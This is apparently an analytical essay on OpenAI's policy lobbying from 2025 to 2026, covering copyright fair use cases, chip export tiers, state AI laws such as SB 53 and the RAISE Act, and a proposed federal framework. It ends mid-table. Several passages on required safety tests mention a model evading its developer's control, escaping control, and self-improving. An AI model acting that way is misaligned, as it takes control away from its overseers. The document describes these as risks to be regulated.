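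OpenAI got more of what it wanted on testing. The White House recommended that the government lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, and it gave a large role to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, welcomed CAISI's role in setting standards and the plan to develop better evaluations. The government was therefore preparing to do the testing OpenAI had suggested, without offering the legal protection OpenAI wanted in return. At the launch, Trump called for "a federal rule and regulation" on AI, but only Congress could enact one that overrode state laws.

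## Fair use, export controls and China in the 2025 submission

Lehane used competition with China to support all five chapters of the March 2025 submission. On preemption, he argued that state AI laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The China argument matters even more to his requests on copyright and AI chip exports. Without it, OpenAI would just have been asking the government to side with it against authors and publishers, and to open more foreign markets to American AI.

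### The China argument before 2025

Altman had raised the subject in 2023, when he told Senator Welch what could go wrong with a licensing agency. In June that year, he also spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe.

By July 2024 Altman was putting the rivalry with China first. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, an essay for the Washington Post, he described a choice between democratic AI, led by the United States and its allies, and authoritarian AI, and warned that the American lead might not last. He asked for tighter security at AI companies, more data centers and power plants, and clearer export rules. He also wanted new international institutions to set safety norms, and still mentioned an agency like the IAEA as one possible model. A month later, Kwon used the China argument against SB 1047.

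The argument therefore predated Trump's election victory and was at least eight months old when Lehane wrote to the White House. In 2023 OpenAI had treated China as a reason to write rules carefully, but by 2025 it was using China as a reason to remove them. Its international proposals also narrowed, from the safety institutions Altman had wanted to requests that the government represent American companies in standards bodies and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies".

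### DeepSeek R1 as evidence

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, on January 20, 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. On many math and coding tests, R1 did about as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Lehane called R1's abilities "at best on par with several US models", but he concluded from R1 that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

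"Not wide" was a fair reading, although OpenAI had by then announced results from a stronger model, o3. "Narrowing" is harder to support, because showing a change takes at least two measurements and Lehane gave one.

R1 is also poor evidence for the policies he used it to support. While DeepSeek was catching up, American developers were training on copyrighted work without waiting for courts to permit it, and no state had a frontier safety law in force, so neither copyright nor state regulation can explain why the gap closed. DeepSeek credited R1's reasoning mostly to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. OpenAI told reporters it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If that helped close the gap, the remedy is to protect American models from copying. The complaint was awkward for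 OpenAI, because authors were suing it for training on their work without permission.

Lehane could still reply that a small lead, whatever its cause, leaves less room for self-inflicted handicaps. That is a sensible reason to weigh the burden of each rule, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is too burdensome.

He went further and called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He pointed out that Chinese law can require the company to hand over user data, but gave no evidence that the state ran it.

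### The fair use argument

American copyright law allows some uses of protected works without permission or payment. Courts weigh four factors, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took;
4. the effect on the work's market or value.

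If Larkfield copies a newspaper's entire archive to train Heron and then sells access to Heron, it has taken whole articles for profit, which counts against a fair use defense. News reports are partly factual, which helps the defense a little, because copyright protects a writer's expression but not the facts. Most of the dispute would be over whether training is "transformative", meaning that it gives the articles a new purpose, and whether Heron reduces the newspaper's readership or income.

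Lehane argues that OpenAI trains its models "to not replicate works for consumption by the public". He says the models extract patterns, linguistic structures and insights to create something new without eroding the value of the originals. Chinese developers, he argues, will use the same works regardless of the law, and if American developers lose fair use while their Chinese rivals keep access to the data, "the race for AI is effectively over".

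The description of training is accurate but incomplete, because a developer has to copy the works before a model can extract anything from them. The models also occasionally repeat their sources. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. This is about one in 830,000, so ordinary users rarely get copied text, though a billion such conversations would contain some 1,200 cases. The figure is much weaker evidence about the value of the originals, because someone who reads Heron's summary of an investigation may not need the article, even if the summary repeats none of its sentences.

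Lehane's claim that Chinese developers will train on whatever they can get is plausible, though he supported it only by saying there was "little doubt". He reasonably concluded that restricting American companies would not protect American authors from Chinese companies. But the same could be said of privacy law, or any other law that a foreign rival ignores. Governments can also set conditions on what companies sell. The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting European copyright, wherever they trained the models. Enforcing this against a free download like R1 would be difficult.

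The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a developer without fair use would lose access to the data. The developer could still buy licenses, use works whose copyright has expired, or ask for government data, as Lehane did. OpenAI says more than 20 publications had formed partnerships with it by 2024, including News Corp and Condé Nast. Still, agreements with large publishers don't show that a company could find and pay the owners of billions of web pages, and the cost and delay might be serious.

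Even a serious shortage of data would not necessarily end the race. In the submission's chapter on exports, OpenAI assumes that advanced chips matter enough to keep from China, and Lehane also counted energy, talent and money among the deciding factors. A country with better chips and less text could still be ahead. The argument supports only the milder conclusion that losing fair use would put American developers at some disadvantage.

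### What OpenAI asked the government to do

OpenAI's copyright requests did not require a new statute. The company wanted the government to shape the international debate, assess how much data American companies could get, release more of its own data, and follow domestic policy debates and lawsuits, "weighing in" where innovation was at risk. Lehane complained that the United States, unlike some countries, does not clearly protect AI training by statute, but he did not ask Congress to pass such a law.

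OpenAI wanted existing fair use doctrine to continue as the company interpreted it. That interpretation was untested, because no American court had yet decided whether training a large language model is fair use. This was a smaller request than preemption, which depended on Congress. OpenAI also wanted the US government to resist foreign copyright rules that differed from American law. The EU lets rights holders opt out of data mining, and Britain was considering a similar rule.

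The US Department of Justice weighed in almost eighteen months later, on September 1, 2026. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urged the federal court hearing the cases against OpenAI to reject any argument that training on copyrighted texts breaks the law. The department argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (Durkin Richer, 2026).

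The department made a more cautious argument about China than Lehane did. It took no position on whether licensing would be feasible or would threaten the industry's existence, but argued that compulsory licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and favor competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. It added that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which is a reasonable worry about start-ups, though OpenAI could pay them.

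OpenAI's request does not fully explain the department's filing, which the judge is free to disagree with. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing took key agencies by surprise, which does not suggest a long-planned government policy. In March 2026, the White House had also taken the position that training does not in itself violate copyright, while encouraging Congress to consider collective licensing systems for rights holders.

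Rights holders objected. Graham James, a spokesperson for the New York Times, told WIRED that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work those companies had stolen. He said AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, said the filing showed a gross misunderstanding of fair use.

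### The rulings and settlements since 2025

In February 2025, a month before OpenAI's submission, a Delaware judge rejected an AI developer's fair use defense in a case about a narrower kind of AI. The developer, Ross Intelligence, had used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the material for a highly similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

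Developers of large language models did better in two California cases brought by authors. In June 2025, within two days of each other, one judge found that Anthropic's training was fair use and another ruled for Meta. OpenAI cites both rulings as confirming its view. The judges agreed that training was highly transformative, but Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* shows how far they differed on other questions.

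The judges in the Meta and Anthropic cases disagreed about pirated books. The Meta judge did not think that downloading them defeated the fair use defense. The Anthropic judge treated the company's library of pirated copies separately from the training and would not excuse it. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, calls the settlement the year's biggest development in these lawsuits. The payment was for how Anthropic had acquired the books, and the settlement set no price for training on them. Anthropic has continued to release frontier models since, so a very large copyright payment did not stop it from competing.

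The judges also disagreed about competition. If Heron were trained on a thousand romance novels, its users might flood the market with new ones that don't copy a single sentence. The judge in Anthropic's case did not accept this as a harm that copyright law recognizes. The judge in Meta's case did, but he found that the authors had not proved it and explained how future plaintiffs might. If other courts follow him, OpenAI will have to defend Lehane's claim that training leaves the value of existing works intact with evidence for each market.

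Another California judge is considering whether Anthropic could legally train on song lyrics. In October 2026 she seemed open to the fair use defense, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing.

### The cases against OpenAI

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works.

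Stein has dismissed some of the claims, but the main one, about training, survives. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide it by summary judgment, without a trial. OpenAI relies on the two California rulings. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work, whereas it does compete with the Times' journalism. The Times also denies that the training was transformative. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers warn the companies want to copy entire articles freely.

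The Third Circuit's decision does not bind a New York court, but it should help the publishers if they can show direct competition. That will be harder for them than it was for Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building another legal search service, while ChatGPT also writes code and plans holidays. In another setback, the publishers withdrew a study in October after OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

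Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. OpenAI's supporters include library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Hollywood writers' unions back the plaintiffs. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 favorable submissions, including one from the law professor Matthew Sag, who had supported neither party by Hendrix's count.

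The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also took neither side. It argued that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. The Justice Department also argued only about training, as *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) points out. A ruling along these lines would let OpenAI keep the fair use protection for training that Lehane had called essential to the race, but would make it pay for live news. *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (The Authors Guild, 2026) reports that by November 24, 2026, both sides had filed their final briefs in the authors' case and Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.

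### Export tiers and market share

OpenAI's other request was to change the "AI diffusion rule", which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three groups to control where advanced AI chips could go. OpenAI wanted to keep the groups but move many countries into the top one.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 |
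|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 18 close allies and partners, with no national cap on chips | Allies, plus countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and pose a low risk of passing chips to China |
| Tier II | Most other countries, each with a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, plus some exceptions | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other technology leak, with a route into Tier I |
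| Tier III | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, almost entirely cut off | China and a small group of aligned or embargoed countries, with existing controls kept and perhaps widened |

The caps had a security purpose. If a country can import unlimited chips, smugglers have more to divert, Chinese companies have more to rent, and the largest training runs may move abroad. OpenAI proposed replacing the caps with conditions on data centers. Operators would have to protect model weights, vet their staff, avoid Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips, and refuse work for the Chinese military. These conditions are more precise than a cap, since a well-guarded data center is safer than a poorly guarded one of the same size. But they require far more inspection, and a cap still limits the damage when inspectors miss something.

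In the submission, OpenAI was less keen on export controls for models. The diffusion rule restricted the export of unpublished weights for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for safety rules. Lehane wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting the weights with getting American models into use.

OpenAI explained the aim of the export controls chapter in sales terms. The "Total Addressable Market" was the entire world except China and its few allies. The "Serviceable Addressable Market" was the countries that preferred to build on "democratic rails", and the government should help as many of them as possible to commit. The security argument is that a country running on American chips and models depends on Washington instead of Beijing, and that China gains no money or influence there. The fear of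 dependence on China is reasonable, since governments have found Huawei's telephone networks expensive to remove. But the same policy would also enlarge the market for OpenAI's products and push DeepSeek, a free competitor, out of part of it. Security and commercial interest would lead to nearly the same measures, so readers can't tell from the proposal which mattered more.

The proposal's goals of expanding the market and promoting democracy conflict when a country is a good customer but not very democratic. OpenAI listed three democratic principles: fair competition in a free market, freedom for developers and users, and a bar on governments using AI to amass power and control citizens. To enter the top tier, a country would commit to such principles by deploying AI in ways that "promote more freedoms" for its people. OpenAI left the US government to set out the principles in detail and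 did not say how strictly to apply them, though a strict test would have shrunk the market and a loose one would have made the word "democratic" meaningless.

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule and would not enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department said the rule would have burdened companies and relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. It promised a replacement and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. The rescission removed the caps, as OpenAI had asked, but it also removed the tiers, through which a country might have earned better access by its conduct.

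Nine days later, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, had been in the middle tier. The chips would still need American export licenses, but they would no longer count against a national cap.

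## Preemption in 2025: the Senate hearing, the moratorium vote and state laws

Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, five days before the Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had called a hearing on how to beat China in AI, and he wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet. Altman appeared with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lehane had asked the White House for preemption two months earlier, but only Congress could grant it.

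### Altman's second testimony

*Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, shows that Cruz led into the main question by attacking SB 1047. He called it "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had lost overwhelmingly. Both houses had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and it would not have required anyone's permission to release a model. Cruz then asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

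Cruz asked leading questions, much as Graham had in 2023, and Altman agreed with both of them. Altman's exchange with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, is more informative. Schatz did not think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and he asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of policy that went too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind, and he did not say what he had learned.

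| | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Required above a capability threshold, with specific tests to pass | A heavy-handed version would be "disastrous" |
| Federal role | A new agency that issues and revokes licenses | One "light touch" framework |
| Who develops the standards | A broad range of experts and organizations | The industry first; a government body can adopt them later |
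| Outside testing | Independent audits of whether a model meets the standards | A critical part of OpenAI's own process |
| Main worry about regulation | Slowing American industry and burdening small companies | Slowing American industry |

Altman did not tell Cruz that his proposed licenses would have covered only future models above a threshold, while Cruz was asking about heavy-handed approval for AI in general. That distinction might help reconcile the two columns. Altman instead said that developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country which restricts any of them will lose to one that does not. This is not a reason to oppose testing whether a model can copy itself, since such a test restricts none of the three.

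He gave Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, a more relevant example. OpenAI's staff had a running joke about announcing new features as "not available in the EU", because of the long process required before releasing a model there. Delay is a drawback of prior approval, but a capability threshold would have reduced it, because most new ChatGPT features would not have needed a license under the 2023 plan.

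Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He was more supportive in written answers after the hearing, where he suggested that NIST could improve the science of testing models and help reconcile different countries' rules.

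The case for waiting is fair, since OpenAI itself could not supply a list of tests when Kennedy asked for one in 2023, and a bad standard can be hard to replace. But if the industry decides both what the standards are and when they are ready, it will keep regulating itself until it decides otherwise, and Altman had just told Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, noted that Altman said little about AI safety compared with 2023. His prepared statement did contain a short passage on new risks and on OpenAI's testing. He also predicted in the statement that AI would reach AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He had once reserved licensing for AI at that level, but the statement did not mention it.

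Schatz also asked in writing whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. Altman answered that the company "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use" of AI. When asked the same question about OpenAI's promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul, he said directly that it remained committed to fulfilling them. He may have been reluctant to endorse a Biden program by name, and OpenAI had not stopped testing its models. Still, the seven companies that made the 2023 commitments had said they intended to keep them until regulation took over, and Congress had not passed any.

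Altman was clearest about state regulation. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

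### The ten-year moratorium

Within days, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget legislation known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed the bill on May 22. The moratorium would not have repealed state laws, but it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*.

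The ban would have covered far more than frontier models. Lawfare pointed out that it would have blocked twenty states' laws on election deepfakes and Colorado's law on high-risk AI. California House Democrats wrote that it would also have undone their state's rules on disclosing training data and on telling patients when a medical message comes from AI.

The bill exempted some laws, mainly those that treated AI like any other technology. If Larkfield had used Heron to cheat customers, a state could still have sued under its ordinary fraud law.

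This went well beyond OpenAI's March proposal, which had requested narrow preemption in return for voluntary testing. It would also have undercut that proposal, because Larkfield would have had much less reason to let federal officials test Heron if it was exempt from state AI laws anyway.

The company nevertheless argued on the moratorium's side. In June, as the Senate was preparing to debate it, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the "current patchwork approach to regulating AI isn't working" and would get worse, with serious implications for the race with China. He quoted Vladimir Putin on the importance of winning that race. TechCrunch reported the post and added that Altman had expressed similar views at a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork*. Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, reasonably listed Altman among the measure's supporters, but his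 reported remarks and Lehane's were arguments against a patchwork and would have supported the narrower March proposal equally well.

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but every provision in such a bill must affect the budget. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that enforced its AI laws would risk losing funds. *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) records revisions on June 20 and again on June 30, as the bill reached the Senate floor.

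The last revision was an attempt to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and a person's likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* argued that this condition would cause a lot of litigation and fail to protect the laws the drafters meant to save. For example, a law requiring AI companies to block imitations of singers burdens them almost by definition, and a judge would have had to decide whether the burden was undue.

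Blackburn abandoned the compromise and proposed striking the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because once the deal had collapsed, supporters of preemption had nothing to gain by voting for the losing side. Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted with the majority. The vote did show that a ban on state regulation without federal rules to replace it could not keep the Senate's Republican majority united, and it left OpenAI facing the state legislatures it had hoped to bypass.

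### What SB 53 requires

California was the most important of these. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and the group reported in June 2025. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. In an analysis for its September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

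SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If Larkfield grew enough to qualify and Heron's successor exceeded the computing threshold, Larkfield would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

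When it releases the model, Larkfield must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and says how much outsiders were involved in them. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who work on such incidents are legally protected if they report serious dangers. A smaller developer above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but its release report can be much more basic.

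No official can stop the release. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what the framework must contain, so Larkfield could comply by writing an undemanding one and following it. The bill is a disclosure requirement with penalties, which goes further than a voluntary commitment because Larkfield would break the law by ignoring its own framework or lying about it.

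To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had already weakened the bill considerably:

- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They replaced public disclosure of internal-use risks with the confidential summaries.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the governor's announcement, Wiener thanked him for helping to refine the bill (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

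### Did OpenAI support SB 53 or oppose it?

In September 2026, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. Two weeks earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the bill in 2025. The documents from 2025 do not fully support either account.

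Wiener wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies in July 2025 to ask for their views on SB 53, according to Project Liberty (2025). OpenAI set out its position in August in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter did not mention SB 53, as *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* also reported. Lehane recommended that California consider a frontier developer compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency".

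OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models, so under the rule it would have complied with California's law on the day the law took effect, without doing anything further. An agreement to let CAISI test whether Heron could help with weapons would also have excused Larkfield from publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident to California, even if the agreement covered neither.

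Lehane had some good arguments. The EU code does overlap with SB 53, and making a company write two versions of the same safety plan protects nobody. He also repeated Kwon's point that federal agencies are better placed to test for national security risks. But California could have accepted equivalent paperwork without accepting a signature in its place. It could have let Larkfield submit its European safety plan and still required the incident reports, public summaries and whistleblower protections.

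The letter also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to the 1970 law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked California to exempt smaller developers, because "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". SB 53 already did most of this. Its computing threshold excluded nearly every start-up, and the September amendments reduced the duties of frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

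The committee's September summary of positions lists Anthropic as a supporter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. OpenAI does not appear on either side. Project Liberty similarly describes most industry executives as neutral in public. But Lehane criticized California's approach around the time the law passed, saying that America leads best with nationwide rules.

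Nathan Calvin claims that OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047, according to an article carried by Encode AI (2026). Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, which helped sponsor SB 53 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Kwon said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

Kwon probably described OpenAI's formal position accurately, but Calvin better described what the letter would have achieved, because OpenAI asked for a change that would have released it from most of the law's duties. Lehane's claim of support is hard to justify for the period before the law passed, when Anthropic endorsed the bill by name and OpenAI did not. It fits the period after Newsom signed the law, when OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward harmonization with the federal government.

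OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted in the final text. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance under which developers can report incidents. But those federal rules must be at least roughly as strict as the state's, and neither the EU code nor a voluntary agreement with CAISI qualifies.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin described this publicly in October. The subpoena was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found the company and now runs a competitor, was trying to stop it from changing its corporate structure. OpenAI's lawyers asked about any connection between Encode and Musk, and for Calvin's communications about SB 53.

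Several nonprofit critics received such demands, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, denied receiving any money from Musk.

Kwon defended the subpoenas on X, arguing that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. This is a fair answer as far as it goes. A party that intervenes in a lawsuit can expect questions from the other side, and Musk had an obvious interest in harming a competitor.

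The defense explains the questions about money much better than the request about SB 53, a state bill on safety disclosures that had little to do with a lawsuit over OpenAI's structure. OpenAI's lawyers might have suspected that Musk was also behind Encode's legislative work, but Encode had campaigned for SB 1047 the year before, which was enough to explain its interest in such a bill. The defense fails entirely for groups that had stayed out of the case. Even without bad intentions, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can seriously harm a group with a handful of staff by making it hire lawyers. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

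### The December order and the RAISE Act

In the autumn, Republicans tried again to get preemption through Congress, this time in the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also directed White House officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave states free to protect children from AI.

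SB 53 remained law. The order could make other states hesitate, but the next big one did not hesitate for long.

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June. That version went further than SB 53 by forbidding developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53, and she signed it about a week after Trump's order. The final law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

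OpenAI expressed support for New York's RAISE Act after it was signed, within days of an order meant to discourage state AI laws. The company had asked for federal preemption in March, and it repeated its call for federal legislation. The signed act no longer gave New York grounds to prohibit a release, and it required little that SB 53 did not already require. Because the two laws were similar, they also created much less of a patchwork than two different laws would have.

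By the following spring OpenAI had made this a strategy. In Politico's *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, an interview from May 2026, Lehane described getting big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target. OpenAI later called the approach reverse federalism. It addresses the complaint about 50 sets of rules without requiring Congress to act. Semafor reported in June 2026 that Republican efforts in Congress to override state laws quickly had lost momentum. The approach also gives OpenAI a reason to resist any state that wants to go further than the others, although Lehane wrote in September 2026 that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

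### Leading the Future

Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign in the other direction. He and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, the month of Lehane's letter to Newsom, with commitments of more than $100 million. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025.

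The group supports candidates from both parties who favor a single national framework for AI, and opposes those who want stricter rules. The first opponent it named was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had written and sponsored the RAISE Act. In December 2025, OpenAI expressed support for the act while the group, funded by OpenAI's president, was working to defeat him.

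The Brockmans donated their own money, not OpenAI's. An executive may hold political views that the company does not share, and Andreessen Horowitz has its own interests because it invests in many AI start-ups. A donation from Brockman is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted from any particular bill. But he is a founder as well as the president, and in May 2023 he had put his name to the essay calling for an international inspectorate. Legislators in other states were unlikely to ignore what happened to Bores just because the money came from a personal account.

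Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, wrote that super PACs backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were still spending heavily in September 2026 on a national framework that would override state rules. She argued that this was compatible with OpenAI's work in the states because the industry would have a large part in writing the rules either way. The August letter is consistent with her argument, since it would have let OpenAI satisfy California with agreements it had already chosen to make. Her argument applies less well to a national law that Congress writes over the industry's objections, and more than 250 state lawmakers were by then urging Congress not to override the states before passing meaningful protections of its own, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026).

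## The 2026 proposals for mandatory national rules

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make safety rules mandatory for developers of the most capable models. It made the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), subtitled "A blueprint for a federal framework". The day before, President Trump had issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill, and Altman was in Washington to meet congressional leaders.

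In March 2025, OpenAI wanted protection from state laws in return for voluntary testing. In 2026 it still wanted that protection but offered to accept binding duties.

### What the blueprint would require

OpenAI wanted federal rules to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of successively more capable AI systems. It reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems and thought this might become the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

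Suppose Congress enacts the blueprint while Larkfield is finishing a successor to Heron. Larkfield must test the new model for dangerous hacking and weapons skills, for misalignment, for ways it might escape control, and for how much it could speed up AI research. It must add safeguards and explain why it considers the remaining risks under control. It publishes a safety framework and a report on the model, leaving out trade secrets and security details, and protects the unreleased weights against hackers and its own staff. It hires an outside auditor once a year to check its compliance. It also reports critical safety incidents and may not punish employees who raise credible concerns.

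SB 53 already required much of this, but not the audits, which California's legislators had cut from the bill. OpenAI also wanted organizations certified by CAISI to periodically examine how Larkfield uses its strongest models internally, how it monitors them, and how close they are to recursive self-improvement. A test before release can miss these risks, because a company may use a model in its own research for months before selling it.

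| | OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
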